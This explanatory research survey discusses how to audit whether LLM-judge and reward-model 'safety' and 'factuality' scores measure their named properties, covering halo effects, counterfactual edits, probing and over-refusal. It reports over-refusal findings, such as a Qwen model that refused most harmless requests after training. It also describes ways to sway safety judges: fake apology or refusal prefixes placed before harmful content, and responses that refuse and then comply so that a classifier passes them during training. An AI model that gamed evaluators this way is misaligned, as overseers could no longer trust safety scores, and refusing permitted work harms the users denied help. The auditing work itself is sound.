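When responses come from models of widely varying quality, scores for correctness and style can correlate highly without any halo. Suppose the two correlate at 0.2 among responses from any one model. If half the variation in each comes from differences between models, and the models' average scores on the two correlate perfectly, the correlation across all responses is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. An auditor can reduce this effect by calculating correlations within each model or by comparing models of similar quality. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, differences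 between models made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four question sets when the comparison included only ten current frontier models.

Feuer and colleagues also checked how well each judge's scores on the five criteria predicted its overall verdict. The scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but at most 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. If a single general impression had shaped all of DeepSeek's scores, its overall verdict would have been easy to predict, so the halo effect can't be its only problem.

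An earlier paper by Feuer et al., *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), applied exploratory factor analysis, in which the data determine the factors, to 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments on the same benchmark. It named the three resulting factors "quality", "accuracy" and "brevity".

| Criterion | Loading on "quality" | Loading on "accuracy" | Loading on "brevity" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.103 |
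| Completeness | 0.839 | 0.359 | −0.308 |
| Style | 0.805 | 0.332 | −0.327 |
| Conciseness | −0.103 | −0.023 | 0.598 |
| Safety | 0.097 | 0.179 | −0.020 |

The "quality" factor explains about 65% of the variation in both correctness and style, and the loadings imply that the two correlate at about 0.81. These figures would be the same whether the judge gave well-written answers credit for being correct or the correct answers were better written.

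Safety shares almost nothing with the other criteria: the three factors together explain only 4% of its variation. This could be good discriminant evidence, or the score could be mostly noise. Safety may rarely have been an issue on these questions. In the 2025 study, GPT-3.5 gave no usable safety verdict in 33% of its comparisons, often because it marked the criterion as not applicable. A fair test of a "safety" score needs prompts that have both safe and unsafe responses.

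### Do judges show more halo than people?

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited essay scoring, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before the main data collection. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian students' essays three times on five competencies. Good essays tend to be good on several competencies, so the raw correlations between scores would have exaggerated the halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then calculated the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The "residual halo" is the average correlation between the residuals for different competencies. It is positive when a judge who scores an essay unexpectedly high on one competency also tends to score it unexpectedly high on the others.

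The halo measure averaged 0.264 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another, which suggested that judges were at least as prone to halo as people. But the judges and the people had scored different essays with different rubrics, so Sunkavalli had judges score the two English sets on the same traits as the human raters and analyzed all the scores together.

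| Essays | Judges' residual halo | The two human raters' residual halo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. This is better evidence than the first comparison, but it isn't conclusive, because Sunkavalli planned it after seeing the first result. The human figures also rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 only because the new analysis included the judges. An isolated figure such as 0.264 is therefore weak evidence of how serious a judge's halo is. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

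Human raters show a halo effect too, so if the same people score both safety and factuality, the judge can look better than it is. This is another reason to use a separate group of raters for each label.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once?

When a judge model scores several criteria in one reply, it generates each score from text that includes the earlier ones. A high "safety" score can therefore raise the "factuality" score that follows, an effect called anchoring. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 rated summaries on four qualities in one reply. The researchers moved coherence to different positions in the list, and the later it came, the less closely the coherence scores matched expert ratings.

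*Multi-Crit* (2025) compared joint and separate scoring for judges that handle images as well as text. Joint scoring generally made the judges worse at recognizing when one response was better on one criterion but worse on another. The effect varied between models, and GPT-4o got worse on every measure.

Scoring each competency in a separate call seems to reduce halo. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges score 125 essays this way, the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. The remaining halo may have come from the essays themselves, since an impressive essay can raise a judge's score in all five calls.

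Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria separately changed the scores substantially but mostly preserved the ranking of models. They took this as evidence that joint scoring had not caused the problems they found. But they tested only correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The models were also so unequal that their ranking could have stayed the same even if the judge got better at separating the criteria on individual responses.

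Scoring each criterion in a separate call doesn't make different judges' errors independent. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the language-model judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors when they scored one criterion at a time and 96.8% when they scored the whole rubric. Separate calls also cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google judges, which is easier to justify for an audit than for a training run with millions of responses.

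An auditor can measure the benefit of separate calls by filling in the matrix twice, once with joint scoring and once with separate calls. If the correlation between the judge's safety and factuality scores falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the joint format probably caused much of the overlap. But the same-label correlations of 0.55 and 0.40 have to stay about the same, because separate calls could also lower the 0.80 by making the scores noisier.

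To test for anchoring alone, the auditor can put a randomly chosen "safety" score in the prompt before asking for "factuality". If the "factuality" score rises and falls with the random one, anchoring is a cause of the overlap that is unrelated to the response. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a similar design, showing the judge a random number presented as the score from an earlier evaluation.

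## Change only the named property and see whether the score moves

Safe responses usually differ from unsafe ones in several ways at once, so correlations can't show which difference affects a score. An auditor can separate these differences by editing a response. The auditor makes the response less safe, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the score falls. Then the auditor rewrites the response in ways that don't affect safety and checks whether the score stays the same.

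An edit is construct-changing if it changes the property named by the label, and construct-preserving if it doesn't. The same edit can be either, depending on the label. Adding "you idiot" to "Call your pharmacist" preserves physical safety but changes politeness. The size of the edit doesn't determine its type, since deleting "not" can reverse a medical instruction while a complete paraphrase can leave it intact.

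### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues, whose surface-only test came up earlier, summarize a judge's response to such edits in two numbers:

S = share of construct-preserving edits that leave the verdict the same

R = share of construct-changing edits that change the verdict

S is invariance and R is sensitivity. A judge that calls every response "safe" never changes its verdict, so it has S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but the average of S and R is 0.5 for each, so a single combined number can hide how they fail. A judge that changes its verdict at random 30% of the time has S = 0.7 and R = 0.3, so R counts in a judge's favor only to the extent that it exceeds 1 − S.

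Scores on a continuous scale nearly always move a little, so the auditor has to choose the smallest change that counts. R should also count only changes in the right direction, because a "safety" score that rises when a response becomes more dangerous is worse than one that doesn't move. In this invented example, the same scorer gets quite different results depending on the cutoff.

| Smallest change that counts | S | R |
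| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

To compare two scorers fairly, the auditor can choose a cutoff for each that gives them the same S, and then compare R.

### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues tested how well seven judges, across four domains, could tell whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A claim can be too broad or too strong. Suppose a study supports "Planting trees may reduce flooding in this valley." Changing "this valley" to "all valleys" makes the claim too broad. Deleting "may" makes it too strong, because the evidence for the effect is only suggestive.

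One family of language models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and a third served as the judges. Three people then compared each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. Of 288 edits meant to overstate a claim, at least two of the three people agreed that 246 did. The least successful kind of edit turned a single observation into a general statement, and people confirmed only 58% of those. Without this human check, the researchers would have penalized judges for correctly ignoring edits that didn't overstate the claim.

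The judges gave grades, and the researchers converted these to verdicts using cutoffs chosen so that every judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the edits that should have made no difference. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of those edits and 31.9% of the edits that should have made a difference, so they responded to overstatement but missed it about two times in three. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, detecting 56.1% of the overstatements, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 9.3%. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better.

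Some kinds of overstatement were much harder for the judges than others.

| Edit | Effect on the claim | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Broader | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a neighboring field | Broader | 0.445 |
| Turn one observation into a general statement | Broader | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Broader | 0.299 |
| Remove the conditions of the study | Stronger | 0.379 |
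| Add a word such as "markedly" | Stronger | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge | Stronger | 0.210 |

Overall, sensitivity was 0.383 for broader claims and 0.262 for stronger ones, a gap of 0.121. Sensitivity was higher for broader claims in all seven judges, although the gap for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.003. Resampling the original sentences gave a range of 0.052 to 0.189 for the overall gap. Broadening edits tended to lengthen a sentence and strengthening edits to shorten it, but the gap appeared both among edits that added length and among those that removed it.

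Still, the two groups overlap. The judges reacted more often to missing conditions than to two of the four broadening edits, and another way of grouping the edits, which the researchers tried afterwards, fits the results slightly better. The results for particular edits are probably more useful than the division into two groups. A developer who uses one of these judges for "factuality" should expect it to overlook most cases where a chatbot drops a "may". (The paper's abstract also says that pressure to be accurate affects breadth and strength in opposite ways, but the body of the paper lists that experiment as not yet done.)

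The annotators' disagreements revealed a problem with the construct-preserving edits. Chen and colleagues had set a minimum agreement of 0.75 in advance, and two of the five kinds of edit fell below it. Agreement was 0.689 for padding a sentence with extra words and 0.404 for elaborating on something it already mentioned. One cause was that the model kept padding with phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. With those phrases blocked, most annotators thought the claim had changed in 10.9% of padded sentences, down from 67.4%. But one annotator still thought that describing something more precisely changed what the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never thought so.

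The researchers dropped both kinds of edit, so the S of 0.945 covers formatting, formality and word order but not length, which other research has often found to bias judges.

### Building pairs for "safety" and "factuality"

An auditor can adapt this procedure to other labels:

1. Choose responses from the setting where the developer will use the score, including some mediocre ones that can get better as well as worse.
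2. Write several construct-preserving and construct-changing edits for each response, and make the two kinds about equally large. Otherwise, a score that reacts to any big change will seem sensitive to the named property.
3. Vary irrelevant features in both directions. For example, the unsafe version should be the more polite one in some pairs and the less polite one in others.
4. Ask at least three qualified people to compare the versions without knowing which is the original. They should say which is safer or more factual, if either, and what else differs. Drop the pairs they disagree about, and report how many there were.
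5. Score each version separately, so that a judge can't compare them.
6. Report S and R for each kind of edit.

If a language model writes the edits, it should come from a different family than the judge.

Here, "safety" means not helping anyone harm a person, and "factuality" means the share of claims that are true. This section assumes that every claim about the newsreader is true.

| | Safety | Factuality |
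| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Where does the Channel 6 newsreader live? | Which planet is the hottest? |
| Original | She lives in Leeds with her two dogs. | Venus is the hottest planet in the solar system. |
| Construct-preserving edit | Her home is in Leeds, and she has two dogs. | The hottest planet in the solar system is Venus. |
| Construct-changing edit | She lives at 14 Mill Lane with her two dogs. | Mercury is the hottest planet in the solar system. |

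The safety score should drop when the answer reveals an address that a stalker could use. Neither version refuses or apologizes, so a score that only tracks refusals would fail this test. If the auditor had asked a model to make the second version safer, the model might have returned a polite refusal, which would also change the tone, length and helpfulness.

A factual edit can change more than the intended fact. If the original had added that the planet's thick atmosphere traps heat, changing "Venus" to "Mercury" would have created a second error, because Mercury has almost no atmosphere. False statements are also often unusual, so a score could do well just by penalizing unfamiliar sentences. The example avoids this because people often assume that Mercury is the hottest planet, since it is closest to the Sun. A good set of pairs should include both surprising truths and familiar mistakes.

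Each pair can test both labels, because the address changes only safety and the planet changes only factuality. If both scores fall in both cases, they don't distinguish the two properties.

### Do the other scores stay put?

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran this kind of test on LLM judges of summaries and other short texts. They applied 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one quality, to 1,000 texts. Human reviewers checked a sample to confirm which qualities each edit should affect. When the reviewers used the most detailed definitions of the qualities, their answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

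The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 took off after four of the edits, on a five-point scale.

| Edit | Non-contradiction | Grammaticality | Fluency | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradict the source | 3.68 | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.52 |
| Misspell words | 1.22 | 3.65 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Negate a statement | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

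In one example, a summary says that a man thinks other brands are better than Apple, and the edited version contradicts this by saying he considers Apple the best. The edited version is just as grammatical, but edits like this lowered grammaticality scores by 2.78 points on average. This is stronger evidence of a halo effect than a high correlation between the two scores, because the researchers introduced the error themselves and knew the grammar was still sound.

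The judge also penalized some changes too little. Deleting a sentence reduced the informativeness score by only 0.11, and negating a statement reduced the non-contradiction score by only 0.61. A test of invariance alone would not have detected this failure. Hu and colleagues had already tested both invariance and sensitivity when Chen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured how sensitive judges are to changes in the construct.

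GPT-4 changed its scores more reliably in response to edits that should have affected them, but also more often in response to edits that shouldn't have. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Even when given no criterion, they penalized contradictions and bad grammar, which suggests that they were applying a general standard of quality regardless of the prompt. These models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about today's judges, but an auditor can repeat the test on a new judge in an afternoon.

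### Rewriting twice

Writing edits by hand is slow, and a language model that does it often changes too much. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to remove some of these side effects. They wanted to estimate the average effect of a property W on a reward:

effect of W = average of [r(response with W) − r(same response without W)]

The obvious method, asking a model to add or remove the property and comparing the rewrite's score with the original's, can go wrong. Reber and colleagues showed how with a property that shouldn't matter, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one.

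One of these reviews got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite also got −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

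The method works if the model makes the same kinds of other changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the response has the property. Correcting typos roughly fits these conditions, but rewriting for safety often won't. A model might add advice to see a doctor whenever it makes an answer safer, and remove that advice whenever it makes an answer more dangerous. The advice would then appear only in the safe version of each pair, and its effect on the reward would look like an effect of safety, so people still have to check what changed.

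Reber and colleagues also estimated each property's effect on several leading reward models by comparing average rewards for responses with and without it. This method made length, complexity and helpfulness seem much more influential than the double rewrites did. Some of what researchers call length bias may therefore come from other differences between long and short responses.

The effect of adding a property can differ from the effect of removing it, so an auditor should report both. A "safety" score might fall sharply when a safe answer becomes dangerous but barely rise when a dangerous answer becomes safe. The average effect can also be close to zero because large changes in opposite directions cancel out, which is a reason to report R alongside it.

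### Edits applied to reward models

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 reward models withstand edits meant to preserve meaning. Five kinds of edit changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five changed the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text. For each pair of responses, the paper used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the model's confidence in the better one before and after the edit.

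The researchers used a permutation test to check whether confidence had fallen by more than chance would explain. If an edit has no systematic effect, each change in confidence is as likely to be a rise as a fall. The test therefore flips the signs of the changes at random many times and counts how often the overall fall is at least as large as the real one. Suppose a dataset has five pairs and confidence falls for all of them. Only one of the 32 combinations of signs gives a fall that large, so the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. The researchers also calculated an effect size, the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

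On general chat, the results table shows a significant fall for 22 of the 26 models after at least one kind of edit, and for 15 after edits from both groups. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 21.) Synonyms and translation caused the most trouble. ArmoRM's effect sizes were 0.35 for synonyms and 0.50 for translation, and it showed no significant fall after any of the other eight edits.

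These results concern ArmoRM's composite score, so they don't show how its "safety" head would behave. The test also counts only falls in confidence against a model. Reformatting responses with more structure substantially raised one Skywork reward model's confidence in the better response (effect size −0.49), so the test doesn't penalize that model's clear sensitivity to formatting. The test also wouldn't detect an edit that raised both responses' scores equally, even though such an edit could push a "safety" score past a fixed threshold.

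The edits may also have changed the meaning of the responses. One edit expanded responses into more detailed versions, much like the elaborations Chen and colleagues had to drop.

Zang and colleagues then trained chatbots with ten of the reward models. The worse a reward model had done in the test, the further its chatbot trained on edited data tended to fall behind the one trained on clean data (rank correlation −0.881). They had picked five models with low risk and five with high risk, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would across all 26. The test measures only invariance, so even a perfect result would not show whether a score changes when it should.

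*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) tests edits that were meant to change which of two responses a reward model prefers. GPT-4o made the preferred response worse, or the other one better, on each of 15 attributes such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. The paper reports how often each kind of edit reversed the preference.

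Three small reward models from OpenAssistant provided a useful check on the method, because only one was trained on Anthropic's "harmless" data. On prompts from that data, this model's preferences were most likely to reverse when the better response was changed to be more harmful or to stop avoiding the question. The method therefore found a difference that the training data gave good reason to expect.

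In an example about betting on dog fights, the same model correctly preferred the response that avoided the question, but its reward for that response unexpectedly rose when GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added incorrect information. Two larger reward models also preferred disrespectful versions.

In another example, two models both preferred a response that protected the owner of a phone number. The model without the "harmless" training reversed its preference after edits to the response's appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness and informativeness. The other model reversed its preference only after edits to sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this second model had a more trustworthy reason for its choice. That's plausible, but it is only one example, and some preferences may have survived because the original rewards for the two responses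 were further apart. Attributes such as "sensitivity" and "harmlessness" also overlap, so an edit aimed at one will often change the other. An auditor who wants to measure the size of an effect should report the change in the score as well as whether the preference reversed.

### Can the model's internals show what a score measures?

An auditor with access to a reward model's weights can examine the representation from which a head computes its score. The usual method, called probing, is to train a simple classifier to predict a property from that representation. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains information about the property.

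In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MRMBench from six such tasks, including harmlessness and correctness. They kept each reward model frozen and trained a classifier on its representation. On the easier, two-answer version of the harmlessness task, the best reward model reached 90.9%. But three Llama chat models with no reward training reached 77% to 80%, so much of the information was available without it.

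The score may not use information that a probe can find in the representation. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is the length in hundreds of words. A probe can identify harmful responses perfectly from the first number. But if the head's weights are 0 and 0.5, the score depends only on length, so making a response harmful without changing its length would not change the score.

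A failed probe can be more informative, because a linear head can't recover a distinction that no linear probe can find. Two of the reward models in MRMBench, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, scored only 54.5% on the easier harmlessness task. That their scores are identical suggests that both classifiers gave the more common answer every time. The representations may have lacked the information, but the classifiers may instead have trained too briefly, and an auditor should rule that out before blaming the reward model.

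Huo and colleagues also propose a way to tell which properties a reward model relies on for a given response. They group the representations of labeled responses into clusters for each property, then measure how close the new response is to the center of each cluster. They interpret a shorter distance as greater reliance on that property. However, the calculation doesn't use the head's weights, so two heads on the same network would get identical distances even if one responded only to harm and the other only to length. The distances helped identify which rewards to trust, and using them improved a chatbot's win rate by 5.2 points, but these results don't show that the distances measure which properties affect the score.

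Another approach is to trace the score through the network. The representation is a sum of outputs from many components, so the score is also a sum:

r = w · (input representation) + w · (output of component 1) + w · (output of component 2) + … + b

w is the head's list of weights and b is a constant. Each term is a component's apparent contribution to the score. To find out what a component actually does, researchers replace its output with the output it produced for a different response, run the rest of the network again, and see how much the score changes.

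Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared each component's apparent contribution to the score with the effect of replacing its output, for 64 components in each of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Components with larger apparent contributions did not tend to have larger effects. The rank correlations averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last layer made the largest apparent contribution, 5.60 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. The largest effect, 30.31 points, came from replacing the first layer's output.

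One reason is that every later layer builds on the first, so changing the first affects them all. Nadaf also suggests that other parts of the network can compensate for a missing late layer. The apparent contributions can still be arithmetically correct, but an auditor shouldn't use them as evidence that a particular component causes a "safety" score.

The result comes from one pair of responses for each of three properties, so the averages could easily change with more data. Replacing a component's output can also be misleading. The preferred and rejected helpfulness responses differed by an average of only 6.4 points on Skywork, so an effect of 30 points suggests the replacement may have put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces. "Safety" in this experiment refers to the kind of test pair, not to ArmoRM's safety head. The software averages the weights of all 19 heads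 by default.

Nadaf also looked for directions in the representation that correspond to concepts such as confidence and hedging. Moving Skywork's representation along the "confidence" direction raised the reward by about 0.77 points per unit, and moving it along the "hedging" direction did so by about 0.71. Since confidence and hedging are close to opposites, the two directions probably have something in common that neither name describes. Before relying on a "hedging" direction, an auditor would need to check that it responds to an added hedge and not to more formal wording.

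## Find out what a "safety" score responds to

Refusals are usually safe, but they are also usually apologetic and polite, and chatbots tend to give them on alarming topics. A "safety" score that responded to any one of these features could look accurate on most data. To check for this, the auditor needs comparisons that include unsafe responses with that feature or safe responses without it. In this table, "safety" means not giving harmful help.

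| Rival explanation | Comparison | Result if the score measures safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal wording | Put "I can't help with that" in front of a dangerous answer | The score stays low |
| Apology | Add "I'm sorry you're dealing with this" to any answer | The score stays the same |
| Tone | Rewrite a dangerous answer politely and a refusal rudely | Neither score changes |
| Topic of the prompt | Score good answers to harmless questions that sound alarming | The scores are high |
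| General capability | Compare chatbots of different sizes with the same safety training, then chatbots of the same size with different safety training | The scores follow the amount of harmful help, whatever the size |

### Apologies and refusal wording

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of chatbot responses that people had compared for safety. One test paired each response with a copy that was identical except that it began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." A user who asked for tweets promoting a conspiracy theory, for example, still got them after the apology. The judge had to say which version was safer or declare a tie, and a tie was the right answer. The score was the percentage of verdicts for the apologetic version minus the percentage for the plain one, so 0 means no preference and 100 means the judge always chose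 the apology.

In a second test, which was closer to normal use, the judge compared responses from two different chatbots. The researchers measured how much one chatbot's win rate changed when all its responses began with the apology.

| Judge | Preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate, in points | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 68% |
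| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 70% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

The effect was much smaller in the second test, probably because the judges had real differences to judge. But a 15-point change could easily reverse the ranking of two similar chatbots, and Command R would have moved them in the opposite direction.

A judge's agreement with people was a poor predictor of how much an apology would sway it. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human verdicts most often and still strongly preferred the apologetic copy, while Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement and hardly reacted to the apology. One reason may be that half the pairs concerned the sexual abuse of children, where refusing is nearly always right, so an apology was probably a good clue to the human verdict. Another may be that the researchers encouraged annotators to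 pick the better-written response when both were equally safe, so a judge that correctly declared a tie would often have disagreed with them.

The added sentence both apologizes and claims to refuse, so the experiment can't show which of the two influenced the judges. An auditor could test "I'm sorry" and "I won't answer this" separately.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried majority votes. The best panel had three judges, which they picked for their agreement with people, robustness and opposing biases. It was less sensitive than most single judges but still favored apologies. Since they picked the panel using results on the same responses, it might do worse on new ones.

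These judges are all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) added opinions, appeals to authority and claims of safety to the end of harmful responses. These additions rarely changed the verdict of Jev, the judge that returns only probabilities, but none of them was a fake refusal.

Safety classifiers still seem to mislabel responses that open with a false refusal. Lee and colleagues also trained a chatbot using WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the reward. Late in training, WildGuard passed with high confidence 310 responses that another model, gpt-oss-120b, labeled harmful. Most of them opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. A third model, Qwen3Guard, classified only 18 of the 310 as unsafe. No person checked these responses, and gpt-oss may have been too strict. When people reviewed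 a different set, which Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, they found only 13.3% harmful. Still, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard both differed from gpt-oss on hundreds of responses, so an auditor should include responses that refuse and then comply in any test.

### Tone and topic

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that small changes, such as to the style of a response, could raise a safety judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. So a developer who changes a chatbot's style and its safety training in the same update can't attribute a better "safety" score to the training.

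The topic of a prompt can determine the result regardless of the response. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese chatbot, Claude served as the judge and declined to score two of the six safety prompts, whatever the chatbot had answered. The "safety" average therefore covered only four prompts, but nothing in the original report indicated this. An auditor should count the missing scores for each prompt, especially since a judge is most likely to decline on the most dangerous topics.

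How well judges perform also depends on the topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at identifying explicit harm such as violence. Good results on violent prompts are therefore weak evidence that a judge can score the answer about warfarin.

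Rewriting the rubric may not fix this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested how 13 judges responded to new information about the situation or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when it conflicted with what they already treated as safe. A developer who defines safety in the prompt should check that the scores change when the definition does.

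### Why a test made only of harmful prompts is misleading

On harmful requests, refusals and safe responses are nearly the same set. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 60, gives harmful help with 35, and responds to the other five with safe advice instead of refusing. A score that only detects refusals classifies 95 of these responses correctly. The auditor then adds 100 harmless requests, of which the chatbot answers 80 and refuses 20. All 100 new responses are safe, but the score classifies only the 20 refusals correctly. Its accuracy over all 200 responses is 57.5%, down from 95% on the harmful requests alone.

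Several collections of prompts test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, for example, matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used it in an audit of more than seven million responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives judges separate rubrics for prompts that call for a refusal and prompts that call for an answer. A judge that always picked the refusal would do well on the first group and badly on the second.

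The auditor needs both harmless prompts and the right responses to them. Suppose one user asks how to get into a neighbor's email account and another asks how to get back into their own.

| Account | Response | Refusal detector | Accurate safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbor's | Refuses | High | High |
| Neighbor's | Explains how | Low | Low |
| User's own | Refuses | High | High |
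| User's own | Explains how | Low | High |

Only the last row separates the two scores. The auditor can write all four responses by hand, so the test works even if current chatbots rarely refuse the prompts. Such refusals are increasingly rare. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the classic over-refusal collections close to saturated across six models. Saturation is a bigger problem for people comparing chatbots, who need harder prompts.

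The third row shows why over-refusal doesn't prove that a safety score is mislabeled. Refusing to help someone recover their own account is annoying but harmless, so a score that accurately measures harmful help gives the refusal full marks. A chatbot trained on that score alone could learn to refuse everything. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses a safety reward of this kind, which depends only on how harmful the final answer is. To keep the chatbot from refusing everything, it also adds training on harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness.

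Lee and colleagues' results show how much a test that uses only harmful prompts can miss. They trained two chatbots with Jev, rewarding a low probability of harm on harmful prompts and a low probability of refusal on all other prompts. They ran the training twice for each chatbot.

| Chatbot | Successful attacks on HarmBench | Harmless requests refused on OR-Bench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, before | 28.7% | 28.7% |
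| Llama, after | 4.0% and 15.3% | 25.6% and 15.7% |
| Qwen, before | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Qwen, after | 5.3% and 4.7% | 47.8% and 76.9% |

In one of its two runs, Qwen ended up refusing three-quarters of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, even though the training had penalized refusals of ordinary requests. Judged on HarmBench alone, Qwen would look like the more dependable success.

### Safe RLHF and the attempt to separate harm from helpfulness

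Developers noticed early that a single preference mixes safety with helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate the two when collecting ratings. Crowdworkers first checked each answer against the 14 harm categories from BeaverTails, then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The researchers trained a separate model on each ranking and rewarded the chatbot for helpfulness while limiting its average harm.

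Separating the questions made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. These rates are still modest, since random choices between two answers would agree about half the time. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate ratings but less than 80% of the overall preferences. Training on the overall preference made the chatbot more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

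This is good evidence that asking two questions works better than asking one, but weaker evidence that the answers measure two separate properties. The same people gave both rankings, so a halo effect could still link them. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could struggle to keep the two properties apart, and wrote guides with examples to help them.

The experiment also didn't establish whether "harmlessness" meant anything more than refusal. In the paper's main example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the harmless answer is the one that refuses. The 14 categories don't determine which of two safe answers is safer, so crowdworkers who had to rank such a pair might well have favored the more cautious one. The final chatbot gave harmful answers to 2.5% of the evaluation prompts, down from 53.1%, and people also rated it as more helpful, so it hadn't just learned to refuse.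 But the separate helpfulness reward could have prevented that even if the harm model measured only refusal.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later project on chatbots that handle more than text, made the opposite choice about refusals. Under its guidelines, raters give a refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a useful next step. This discourages lazy refusals, but it brings helpfulness back into a score that was supposed to exclude it. A bare refusal to explain how to become a serial killer would count as safe under the earlier project's "harmlessness" score but earn no points under this one.

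### HarmBench measures more than one behavior

If "safety" often means refusal in practice, it matters whether refusal is a single property. Stewart and colleagues investigated this using HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one safety score for each model. Four of the five could plausibly measure a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, which the researchers call "harmful refusal". Three of those four were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so they hardly distinguish the leaderboard's 81 models. Only HarmBench scores, with a pass rate of 67%, varied enough to analyze.

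The 398 usable HarmBench items consist of 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests with a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model passed an item only if two judges both gave its response the highest mark.

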